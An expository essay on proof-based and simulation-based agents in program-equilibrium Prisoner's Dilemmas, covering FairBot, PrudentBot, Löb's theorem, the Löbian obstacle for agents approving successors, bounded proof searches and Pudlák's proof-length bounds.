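The DefectBot test concerns a game that isn't taking place. The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* objects that a real opponent might notice that DefectBot's code had replaced PrudentBot's and find this much more interesting than the Prisoner's Dilemma. It proposes an agent that considers only the actual match and uses a weak system W and a strong system S. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, the agent defects. Otherwise, it cooperates if S proves that the opponent cooperates, and defects if not.

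This agent exploits CooperateBot, since even a weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. But commenters pointed out that the opponent now needs the consistency proof instead. Suppose the opponent is a FairBot that uses T. It cooperates only if T proves that the agent cooperates, and the agent cooperates only if its search in W fails. So T must prove that the search in W fails, and therefore that W is consistent. If W and T are both PA, both agents defect.

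When two agents of this design meet, each one's strong system S must prove the other's weak system W consistent. The same condition applies to two PrudentBots, with W corresponding to the system that proves cooperation and S to the system used for the DefectBot test.

### Does FairBot punish agents unfairly?

Another reader of the 2013 post proposed two agents of rank 0 that exploit CooperateBot. One cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cannot prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". LaVictoire pointed out that, by the theorem about agents of rank 0, FairBot defects against both.

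The reader wasn't sure that this counted against the new agents. The reader argued that the rational move against FairBot is to cooperate unless FairBot's axioms are inconsistent, in which case FairBot cooperates with everyone and the rational move is to defect. The proposed agent makes the rational move in both cases. FairBot cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it cannot determine which case it is in and defects. The reader concluded that FairBot "unfairly punishes you for defecting against inconsistent FairBots".

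LaVictoire found this take interesting and said he would consider it further, but he still had a strong intuition that a good decision theory should achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. Another commenter asked why, since many other pairs of programs are also in equilibrium with equally good payoffs, and argued that FairBots are less stable than exact-copy programs. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots do as well as everyone else and can spread by chance until DefectBots can exploit them. The commenter thought that PrudentBots would only delay this, because FairBots can spread among them in the same way.

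FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, even though PrudentBot also defects against inconsistent FairBots. To prove that the reader's agent cooperates, FairBot would have to prove its own axioms consistent, because that agent cooperates only if a certain search fails. PrudentBot instead cooperates if its search in PA+1 finds a proof that FairBot's axioms are consistent. FairBot can check that PA+1 contains such a proof without having to accept its conclusion.

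## 2013 to 2025: believing another agent's conclusions is a harder problem

Unlike FairBot, some agents have to believe what another agent has proved. Suppose a computer operates a canal lock that floods if both gates are open at once. A second computer reports a proof that a new control program never opens both gates at once. If the first computer installs the program without checking the proof, it relies on the second computer's code and axioms.

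An agent that reasons in T₁ and acts on theorems of T₂ without checking them needs T₁ ⊢ □_T₂ φ → φ for each theorem φ it might act on. The original worry is largely justified for such agents.

### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that build other agents. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, they refined the work at a November 2012 workshop with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and again at the April 2013 workshop that also produced the theory of FairBot. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which can then do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor.

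*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a version in which agent A builds agent B to pursue a goal and programs B to act only after proving that its action will achieve the goal. Both know their surroundings perfectly, so a correct proof guarantees success. But A doesn't know in advance which action B will choose. If it did, it wouldn't need to build B. So A has to approve B's proofs before seeing them.

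For the canal lock, let safe(c) mean that control program c never opens both gates at once. A installs a program only if T₁ proves it safe. B is a program that keeps the gates shut until T₂ proves some program safe, and then hands the lock over to that program. To approve B, A needs a proof in T₁ that, for every c,

□_T₂ safe(c) → safe(c).

If A and B use the same system T, Löb's theorem makes this impossible:

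1. Suppose T proves □safe(c) → safe(c) for every program c.
2. Let d be a program that opens both gates as its first move. Then T ⊢ □safe(d) → safe(d).
3. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ safe(d).
4. The record of d's first move is a finite text, so T also proves that d is not safe. T is inconsistent.

Giving B a stronger system doesn't help. If T₁ can prove that T₂ contains all its theorems, then T₁ ⊢ □_T₁ φ → □_T₂ φ. Together with □_T₂ φ → φ, this gives T₁ ⊢ □_T₁ φ → φ, and Löb's theorem applies as before. T₁ can therefore prove □_T₂ φ → φ only for statements φ that A could already prove without B.

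This is the *Löbian obstacle*. It prevents A from approving even an exact copy of itself, although the copy would make the same decisions as A.

### From PA+3 down to PA

The partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker system. Suppose A uses PA+3 and B uses PA+2. PA+3 can prove that B installs only safe programs:

1. Suppose PA+2 proves that c is safe, but c opens both gates at some point.
2. A record of c's run up to that point is a finite text, so PA+2 also proves that c is not safe.
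3. PA+2 is then inconsistent, which contradicts an axiom of PA+3. So c is safe.

B can approve a third agent that uses PA+1 in the same way. A doesn't have to examine that agent separately, because installing it is one of B's choices of program, which the proof above already covers.

| Agent's system | Axiom that lets it approve the next agent | Next agent's system |
|---|---|---|
| PA+3 | PA+2 is consistent | PA+2 |
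| PA+2 | PA+1 is consistent | PA+1 |
| PA+1 | PA is consistent | PA |
| PA | None in this sequence | None in this sequence |

After three handovers, the last agent cannot approve a successor as strong as itself. Starting with a stronger system only postpones this. An agent that uses ZFC can approve a successor that uses PA+n for any n, but once it picks n, only n handovers remain.

Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, a control program might search for a contradiction in PA+2 and open both gates if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when PA+2 is consistent, so PA+3 can prove it safe but PA+2 cannot. The first agent could have installed it, but none of its successors will. Nobody would want this program, but people usually build a successor to prove more than its predecessor, and here it must prove less.

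### Claims that something will happen

In this example, A only had to know that B's system was consistent, because safe(c) states that something *never* happens, and if that is false, a finite record refutes it. Even a false axiom can be harmless for such claims. PA+1 proves that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, so an agent that uses PA+1 can accept every safety theorem of an agent that believes PA is inconsistent.

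But a canal lock also has to let boats through. Let w be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and opens a gate if it finds one. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that w will open the gate, but w never does, because PA is consistent.

The difficulty remains even if all the axioms are true. Suppose an agent using PA+1 wants to trust a successor using PA when it claims that a gate will open. The agent must prove "if PA proves that w opens the gate, then w opens the gate". The axioms of PA+1 imply that w never opens the gate, so PA+1 would have to prove that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. That is equivalent to proving the consistency of PA+1, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

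To trust the next agent's claims of every kind, each agent's system needs □φ → φ as an axiom for every statement φ, where the box stands for provability in the next agent's system. Assuming that the next system is consistent isn't enough. Systems with these axioms exist, but each agent's system must still be stronger than the next one's, because the argument from Löb's theorem still applies.

FairBot avoids all this because a proof in its game helps bring about what the players care about. If FairBot plays another FairBot, the opponent cooperates when it finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, and the opponent's cooperation is what FairBot is trying to predict. B installs c when it finds a proof that c is safe. A can see that in B's code, but A needs to know whether the gates will stay shut, and no instruction in B's code makes c safe.

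### Handing over the proof

The obstacle concerns proofs that A hasn't seen, since A can check any proof that B shows it. One reader had proposed something similar for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the discussion under *AI cooperation in practice*, so that the programs could avoid their enormous searches. Each program receives its opponent's source code and a proof from the opponent. The proof must show that the opponent cooperates if the proof the opponent receives is valid. A program cooperates if it receives a valid proof of this, and defects otherwise.

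These proofs are easy to write, because each program's code contains the instruction in question. They don't require Löb's theorem, and PA is strong enough for them. A checks B's text against A's own axioms. If the text passes, it proves a theorem of A's system. B's other axioms make no difference, even if they are inconsistent.

As the reader stated it, the scheme has a gap if the programs use different checkers. Suppose B's checker rejects everything. B can still supply a correct proof of the statement "if the proof B receives passes, B cooperates", because no proof ever passes. A accepts this proof and cooperates, B defects, and A gets 0. A can close the gap by running B's checker on the proof it is about to send. The check always finishes, so A can find out whether B will accept the proof.

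If B's proof uses an axiom that A lacks, A's checker rejects the proof, but A can still learn from it. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so A can turn the ones it lacks into conditions. For example, a proof of φ in PA+1 becomes a proof in PA of "if PA is consistent, then φ". A then has to decide only whether to accept that one assumption, rather than everything B might prove. If A reasons from PA+1 and B's proof relies on ¬Con(PA), A obtains only "if PA is inconsistent, then φ", which is useless to A because its axioms rule out the condition.

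So the lock's computer could stay in place and check each proof before installing a program. But it can't use this method to hand over the checking. If it leaves behind a simple checker that installs whatever T proves safe, it has to approve that checker in advance, and the checker is another successor that acts on proofs in T.

### A belief in soundness outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argued in 2021 that the obstacle comes from expecting logic to provide something it cannot. To act on its own proofs in a logic L, an agent must already believe that L is sound. On this view, that belief gives it the same reason to trust any other agent's proofs in L, so it can leave the proving to a subordinate with more computing power.

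The post compares the obstacle to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about what our actions will cause. As an example of unsound reasoning that doesn't involve Löb's theorem, it describes a chess program that lacks the castling rule and so draws false conclusions about some positions, however carefully it reasons. The post proposes that an agent treat the soundness of its reasoning as a hypothesis, test it against the world, and change its logic, or its interpretation of the symbols, when the hypothesis fails.

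Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, objected in the comments. Adding to L the belief that L is sound gives a larger system, L′, which doesn't include the belief that L′ is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but it cannot trust other agents that use L′, including its own future self.

The post had claimed that writing the belief down as an axiom would make L′ inconsistent. Demski pointed out that this confuses two axioms. "L is sound" is harmless if L is sound, but "L together with this axiom is sound" leads to a contradiction in any system strong enough for Gödel's theorem. He was right, and the soundness axioms in the descending chain above are of the harmless kind.

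He also asked what the agent would do differently. It could carry the belief "in its back pocket", but the 2013 proofs would still apply to it unless the belief affected its decisions. The post's author replied that the agent's reasoning doesn't change and that A isn't required to prove soundness. On this view, B's further beliefs don't matter as long as B produces valid proofs in L, and a definition of trust that stops an agent from trusting itself must be bad.

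The reply works if B only supplies proofs for A to use, but not if B is to replace A. Suppose A installs B because A believes, without a proof in L, that L is sound. A's decisions then depend on L′, which is L plus that belief. If B has the same design, its decisions also depend on L′, so A's belief in the soundness of L isn't enough to justify trusting B. A can approve B if B is limited to L, but then B cannot approve a copy of itself. The belief therefore gives A only one step in the descending chain of successors, as an extra axiom would.

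Demski later wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and that the 2013 paper had presented Löb's theorem only as an apparent obstacle. That is a fair point about the word "trust", but a program that installs only what it can prove safe will still not install its own copy.

Replacing proof with belief doesn't avoid Löb's theorem either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists what the theorem's proof needs from any notion of belief. The agent must believe every theorem of the logic, believe what follows from its beliefs, believe that it has those beliefs, and be able to consider self-referential sentences. The most common formal logic of belief meets the first three conditions and has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom too, since it believes every theorem.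 If we allow self-reference, the argument that derived Gödel's second theorem from Löb's then shows that the agent believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

One can defend the standard logic by leaving self-referential sentences out of its language. Ahrenbach thinks this makes it a poor model of people, who can easily consider sentences like "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". He proposes weaker axioms instead. Either way, an agent that meets all four conditions cannot consistently believe that its beliefs *as a whole* are free of contradiction. It can believe this only of a weaker part of them, as L is a part of L′.

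### Successors in 2025

Demski returned to the subject by studying agents that weigh probabilities instead of searching for proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other when given the chance. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. For any such plan, there is an equally good one in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then acts as the modified agent would have. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.

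An agent that decides one situation at a time has later decisions to trust, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red in the other round, red is the better choice in this one, so it can get stuck on red. To prove that such an agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never gets stuck like this. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The proof therefore still assumes something close to self-trust, even though Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here.

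They then try more detailed assumptions, including one about how well the agent foresees its own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note on their paper, allows this foresight to be slightly wrong. The error carries over to the final result without growing, but the note doesn't guarantee that the agent won't modify itself.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post from 2025, still uses proofs but changes what the agent has to prove. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. Its designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. If the program accepts Y only when T proves that every program in every chain from Y accepts the chocolate, it cannot accept itself, for the same reason as in the canal lock example, with a successor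 that refuses chocolate in place of the program that opens both gates.

The post replaces this requirement with a weaker one. Call a program X *good* if it accepts the chocolate and if, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about provability, so the diagonal lemma supplies it. Now let Bot accept the chocolate, and let it accept Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. "Bot is good" then comes down to

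for every Y, □good(Y) → □good(Y),

which is trivially true. T proves it, so Bot accepts itself, and its successors don't have to use weaker and weaker systems. According to the post, people had suggested the idea at least 13 years earlier. One commenter worried that the self-referential definition might have several solutions, so that Bot would accept its copies but reject close variants. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

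The designer still has to assume that T is reliable. Bot proves only that its successors will come with proofs. As the post acknowledges, concluding that they will accept the chocolate requires T to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose T is PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA). Then T proves its own inconsistency, and therefore proves that every program has a proof of goodness in T. Bot will then approve a successor that takes the chocolate but approves every program as its own successor, so the next program in the chain may refuse the chocolate.

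Bot also rejects some successors that it arguably should accept. The post's example is a program that accepts Y if T proves *that T proves* that Y is good. For Bot to accept this program, T would have to prove □□good(Y) → □good(Y) for every Y, including one that refuses chocolate. For that Y, the statement amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem T could prove this only if it also proved its own inconsistency.

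A successor with stronger axioms fails in the same way. Suppose Bot uses PA and the successor searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If Y refuses chocolate, a proof in PA+1 that Y is good would show that PA+1 is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA would again have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which it cannot do if it is sound. So Bot can hand over to a successor that uses PA, but not to one that uses PA+1, even though the added axiom is true.

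## 2014 to 2022: limited proof searches, and agents that simulate instead of proving

Most of the agents described so far search through all proofs, however long, which no computer can do. A FairBot that runs on a computer has to stop at some length, say k symbols, and defect if it hasn't found a proof by then. If k is very small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than k. Barasz and colleagues stated in 2013 that two FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough. Andrew Critch gave a general proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and published a version of it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

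### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Let □[k] φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols in a fixed formal system S. Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate".

*Bounded Löb's theorem.* Let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows fast enough. If S proves that □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for every k, then for some number K, S proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

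Critch assumes that S can represent every computable function, as PA can, and that writing a number k in S takes about log k symbols, as it does in binary. S must also allow abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear in full only once in a proof. The notation matters because a proof about a program with a limit of one billion has to include that number, which takes 30 digits in binary but more than a billion symbols in PA's usual notation, where each number is built by repeatedly adding 1 to zero.

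How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists. If φ has a proof of k symbols, let E(k) be the number of symbols that S needs to prove □[k] φ. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical proof systems. If so, f only needs to grow faster than log k, as (log k)² and k both do.

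The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of lengths. Critch picks a second limit, g(k), that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). For all large enough k, S proves:

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)), by a version of the diagonal lemma with a variable.
2. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[f(k)] p(k). A short proof of ψ(k), combined with a proof that this short proof exists, gives a proof of p(k), and the total stays under f(k).
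3. □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), the hypothesis.
4. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ψ(k), from lines 1 and 4.
6. □[g(k)] ψ(k), as explained below.
7. p(k), from lines 4 and 6.

The argument treats all values of k together because of line 6. Lines 1 to 5 form a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the resulting proof fits within g(k).

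When a FairBot with limit k plays its copy, the hypothesis holds with f(k) = k, because its code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof within k symbols. The two therefore cooperate once k exceeds K. Critch doesn't calculate K, so a programmer can't use the theorem to work out how large the limit has to be.

### What can differ between two limited agents

Critch also covers agents that aren't copies of each other. Suppose agent A has limit m and agent B has a much larger limit n. Any proof about B has to mention n, which takes about log n symbols, so if n is large enough, every such proof exceeds A's limit. Critch therefore gives each agent an extra allowance, G(ℓ), that grows with the length ℓ of its opponent's code. He calls an agent with limit k *G-fair* if S proves that the agent cooperates whenever S has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates.

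*Cooperation theorem.* If G grows fast enough, then for any two designs A and B of G-fair agents there is a number r such that A with limit m and B with limit n cooperate whenever m and n both exceed r.

Here G(ℓ) must exceed 6f(2^ℓ), for some f that meets the condition above and grows more slowly than k. If E is proportional to length, f(k) = (log k)² meets both conditions, and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An agent facing a program of 1,000 characters would then search 7 million symbols beyond its basic limit.

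The two agents can differ in their code and limits. They can also use different programming languages, as Critch and colleagues stress, because arithmetic can describe programs in any language.

The theorem uses a single proof system, S, for both agents, but they can still reason from different axioms. G-fairness requires only that an agent cooperate when a short enough proof exists *in S*. An agent that searches PA+1 accepts every PA proof unchanged, and so does an agent that searches PA+¬Con(PA). Both can be G-fair with PA as S, so they cooperate if their limits are high enough, even though their axioms contradict each other. S is again a shared base system, as in Slepnev's definition of Coop(N). An agent that has to translate PA proofs into another notation needs a higher limit because the translations are longer.

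### Proving that there is no short contradiction

Let Con(T, N) be the statement that no contradiction has a proof in T of N or fewer symbols. For every N, a consistent T that contains PA can prove this about itself by checking every text of up to N symbols. Gödel's second theorem therefore doesn't rule out proofs of limited consistency, and the question is how long they are.

People who discussed these agents online expected the proofs to be very long. In 2010, one commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* thought the difficulty should grow "way faster than linearly" in N. Another wondered whether any method could do much better than listing all the proofs, which would make the length exponential in N. In the 2013 discussion, one participant wrote that a proof in PA that some statement has no proof shorter than N must have at least N symbols. Someone suggested in reply that the length was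 closer to 2^N.

Logicians had already found much better answers. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) reviews results that Pudlák and Harvey Friedman obtained in the 1970s and 1980s. These results show that every proof of Con(T, N) in T has more than N^ε symbols, for some positive ε that depends on T. For one version of first-order logic, Pudlák raised this lower bound to about N/(log N)². Urquhart (2018) cited this bound in a mailing-list post, *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, after another logician asked how hard it would be to prove that PA has no contradiction shorter than 2^1000.

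The lower bound comes from a length-limited version of Gödel's argument, which uses the sentence "I have no proof of N or fewer symbols". If the sentence had such a proof, T could verify the proof in a number of symbols polynomial in N, giving a contradiction of about that length. T can carry out this reasoning, so a short proof that no such contradiction exists would become a short proof of the sentence, which the sentence rules out.

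In the other direction, Pudlák showed that a proof of length polynomial in N is enough for many systems, including PA and the standard axioms of set theory. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a proof of N symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. PA can therefore prove that each axiom in such a proof is true and that each step preserves truth, so the proof never reaches 0 = 1. This argument is far shorter than checking every possible text. For suitable systems with finitely many axioms, its length is at most proportional to N.

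The table compares these results with the guesses. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Source | Length of a proof of Con(T, N) | For N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest guesses, 2010 and 2013 | About 2^N | A number with 301,030 digits |
| Participant in 2013 | At least N | 1,000,000 |
| Pudlák, lower bound in one version of logic | At least about N/(log N)² | 2,500 |
| Pudlák, upper bound for suitable finite lists of axioms | At most proportional to N | 1,000,000 |
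| Pudlák, if the proof may use Con(T) as an axiom | At most proportional to log N | 20 |

So the exponential guesses were wrong. The guess of at least N is slightly above the proved lower bound. The last row is so low because Con(T) covers every length at once, so the proof only has to substitute N.

Proving the limited consistency of a *stronger* system may require much longer proofs. Pudlák conjectured that T has no proofs of length polynomial in N showing that T+Con(T) proves no contradiction within N symbols. If T is PA, the stronger system is PA+1.

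### The search limit that PrudentBot needs

These bounds determine how far a limited PrudentBot must search. Suppose its opponent is a FairBot that searches for PA proofs of up to k symbols. With unlimited agents, proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot amounts to proving FairBot's axioms consistent. Here PrudentBot only has to prove that PA has no contradiction of up to about k symbols. The figure is approximate because the short proof that DefectBot defects adds a few symbols.

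If PrudentBot runs this test in PA, it needs at least k^ε symbols, and a polynomial number in k is enough. PrudentBot's limit therefore has to grow with its opponent's, and if the 2013 guess of at least N is right, it has to be at least about as large. Whatever its limit, PrudentBot will defect against FairBots with sufficiently large limits, even though they are harmless.

If PrudentBot runs the test in PA+1, as in the original design, it needs only about log k symbols. For a FairBot with a limit of one billion, that is the length of a fixed general argument plus a small multiple of 30 symbols. PrudentBot therefore needs the larger search limit only if it tests an opponent in the opponent's own system, without the one extra axiom that PA+1 provides.

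A participant in the 2013 discussion noted this parallel between longer proofs and stronger systems. Another reader had proposed an agent that deliberately uses it. The agent first searches for a proof of up to N symbols that it defects while its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it searches through longer proofs for one that the opponent cooperates. The participant replied that this agent can never cooperate with an opponent that searches only up to N symbols, because the opponent would have to prove that the first search fails. Here the opponent needs the consistency proof, and that proof could again be much shorter if the opponent reasoned from PA+1.

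If its proof searches are limited, a PrudentBot that uses only PA might cooperate with its own copy, which is impossible with unlimited searches. It would need to allow much longer proofs in the DefectBot test than in the search for a cooperation proof, just as the unlimited version needs a stronger system for the test. But the cooperation proof must also show that the copy's test succeeds, and writing out that test in full would take more symbols than the cooperation search allows. PA can partly avoid this, because Pudlák shows that T can prove "Con(T, N) has a proof in T" in about log N symbols, without writing out the proof. This doesn't establish that the proof of Con(T, N) is short enough for the copy to find.

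So it is not obvious that every agent in the 2014 theory has a limited version. In 2016, Critch thought that such versions very probably exist. In 2022, Critch and colleagues called the idea promising but wrote that they did not know whether existing results in logic were enough.

### Two agents that need identical limits

Length limits also expose a weakness in two agents that exploit CooperateBot, both from the 2013 discussion. One defects if it finds a contradiction in PA, and otherwise cooperates only if it finds a proof that the two moves match. It cooperates with an exact copy, since two runs of the same program give the same result, but a reader pointed out that it doesn't cooperate with a copy that has a slightly different length limit.

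Let A have limit m and let B have a larger limit n. Suppose A cooperates.

1. A has found a proof of at most m symbols that the two moves match.
2. If PA has no contradiction of up to m symbols, this proof makes A cooperate, so B cooperates too.
3. B cooperates only if PA has no contradiction of up to n symbols.
4. A's proof, together with a check that A finds it, therefore shows that if PA has no contradiction of up to m symbols, it has none of up to n symbols.

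The reader argued that a proof this short conflicts with the length-limited version of Gödel's theorem. Pudlák's lower bound confirms this when n is vastly larger than m, because adding a proof of Con(PA, m) to step 4 would prove Con(PA, n) in a number of symbols polynomial in m, which is too few. If the limits differ by only a few symbols, the known bounds don't quite establish whether there is a conflict. But A would still have to rule out contradictions longer than its own limit, and the only evident way is to prove Con(PA, n). If that takes at least n symbols, A cannot do it.

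A then defects. B cannot prove that the moves match unless it defects too, because PA proves only true statements. Each gets 1.

The other agent, which cooperates only if it fails to prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", has the same problem. To prove that a copy with a larger limit would cooperate in return, the agent must show that the copy's search for such a proof also fails. If the agent supposes that it cooperates, it can infer that its own search failed up to m symbols, but it needs to show that the copy's search fails up to the larger limit, n.

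So the programmers of these agents would have to agree on the exact limit, much as the programmers of CliqueBots have to agree on the exact text. FairBots don't have this problem because they cooperate when a search succeeds, and a higher limit can only help a search succeed.

### How expensive blind search is

In 2010, Slepnev estimated that his programs' proof of cooperation would be about 10,000 symbols long, so a program that tried every text in order would have to try about 2^10,000 texts. Another participant roughly guessed that a home computer could handle a length limit of 50, that 100 would take a worldwide computing project, and that 500 would take a computer the size of the universe performing one operation per bit in the shortest physically meaningful unit of time. This participant called the theorem a nice result but doubted that it would ever have practical relevance, and Slepnev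 largely agreed.

These figures apply to a search through every possible text. Critch and colleagues also use such a search in their definitions, for simplicity, but they expect their results to hold for programs that search more cleverly. A cleverer search helps less against DefectBot, because a search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates finds nothing, and Slepnev's program must go through its whole list before it defects.

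In 2013, readers asked how PrudentBot would do in a programming tournament then under way, and one participant answered that a proof-searching entry would always run out of time. The participant suggested that both programs instead state their rules as formulas of provability logic in an agreed format, so that each could calculate the outcome without searching for a proof. But each program would then have to recognise the other's format, which would bring back some of the dependence on exact text.

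Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) raise a different difficulty in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, however good the proof search is, but the network is still easy to run.

### Copying the opponent's move by simulation

If two programs each run the other and copy its move, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) is to add a small element of chance:

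> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

Oesterheld compares this agent, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulation takes the place of the previous round.

When two copies play each other, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program has probability ε of cooperating immediately instead of simulating, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

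Let d be the expected number of simulations that one player starts, including simulations within simulations. With probability ε there are none, and otherwise there is one plus another d on average, so

d = (1 − ε)(1 + d), which gives d = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.1, this is 9. The chance of at least 100 simulations is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes cooperates with a defector. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so DefectBot gets 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot averages 1.3 and the simulating agent averages 0.9, where a FairBot would get 1. An opponent that cooperates with the simulating agent gets 3, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3.

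The agent mirrors its opponent without using any axioms, so it needs no assumption about consistency, but it does need an opponent that finishes running. Readers had discussed a similar agent, MimicBot, in 2013, and one objected that it would run forever against an opponent that never answers. Another suggested that it stop the simulation and defect after a billion times n³ steps, where n is the length of the programs. An inner simulation might then stop earlier than it would in a real game, but only if the opponent is very slow.

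With three or more players, the expected number of simulations can also grow without limit. An agent that simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 1.8 simulations on average when ε = 0.1, and each of those starts another 1.8 on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go.

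Critch and colleagues dispute that simulation always takes less computation than proof search. They argue that a proof search can be faster if it first tries statements that would cut short the circular reasoning between the two agents.

### A simulating agent against a proof-based agent

A population might contain both kinds of agent. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that they cooperate with each other. Let F mean that FairBot cooperates with the simulating agent, and M that the simulating agent cooperates with FairBot. PA proves:

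1. □M → F, from FairBot's code.
2. F → M, from the simulating agent's code. It either cooperates at once or runs FairBot and copies its move.
3. □M → M, from lines 1 and 2.
4. M, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the simulating agent therefore cooperates as well.

FairBot has to prove that the simulating agent cooperates whatever random numbers it draws. Oesterheld shows that this requires no theory of probability. He treats the agent as an ordinary program that reads an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the agent cooperates at once when the first three bits are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent. The proof of line 2 considers these two cases separately.

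In line 2, the simulating agent responds to what FairBot does, not to a proof of what FairBot will do. So an agent that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because line 2 is the statement it is trying to prove.

Oesterheld sets length limits aside, but his argument satisfies the hypothesis of Critch's theorem with f(k) = k. A FairBot with a large enough limit therefore cooperates too. With probability 1 − ε, the simulating agent has to run FairBot's entire search, so it saves no time against this opponent.

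The choice of FairBot's axioms makes no difference either, because the four lines still hold if PA is replaced by any system T that contains it. T can be PA+¬Con(PA), or even inconsistent, in which case FairBot cooperates with everyone and the simulating agent copies it.

PrudentBot needs a small change because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the simulating agent sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version instead requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold the programmer sets. The simulating agent defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 1/8, the proof only has to show that seven of the eight possible values of the first three bits lead to defection. If θ is higher than 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects, and the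 simulating agent still cooperates with probability ε.

Oesterheld notes that PA is enough for this test. The simulating agent runs no proof search of its own, so PrudentBot doesn't need to prove any axioms consistent and can establish what the agent does against DefectBot just by following its code.

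## 2023 to 2026: cooperation without Löb's theorem, and the return of the consistency question

Löb's theorem is the hardest step to picture in the argument that two FairBots cooperate. The theorem's proof needs a self-referential sentence unrelated to the game. In February 2023 Andrew Critch published *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem*, a forum post that replaces the theorem with a simpler lemma by James Payor. The lemma makes cooperation easier to prove, but people who used it to design new agents encountered the consistency problem again.

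### Payor's lemma

*Payor's lemma.* Let T be a formal system that contains PA. If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

T proves each of the following lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by P1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so one could finish the proof by applying the theorem. The lemma starts from a stronger hypothesis than Löb's theorem does, so its proof doesn't need P3 or the extra sentence, and the only self-reference left is in the agents' own rules.

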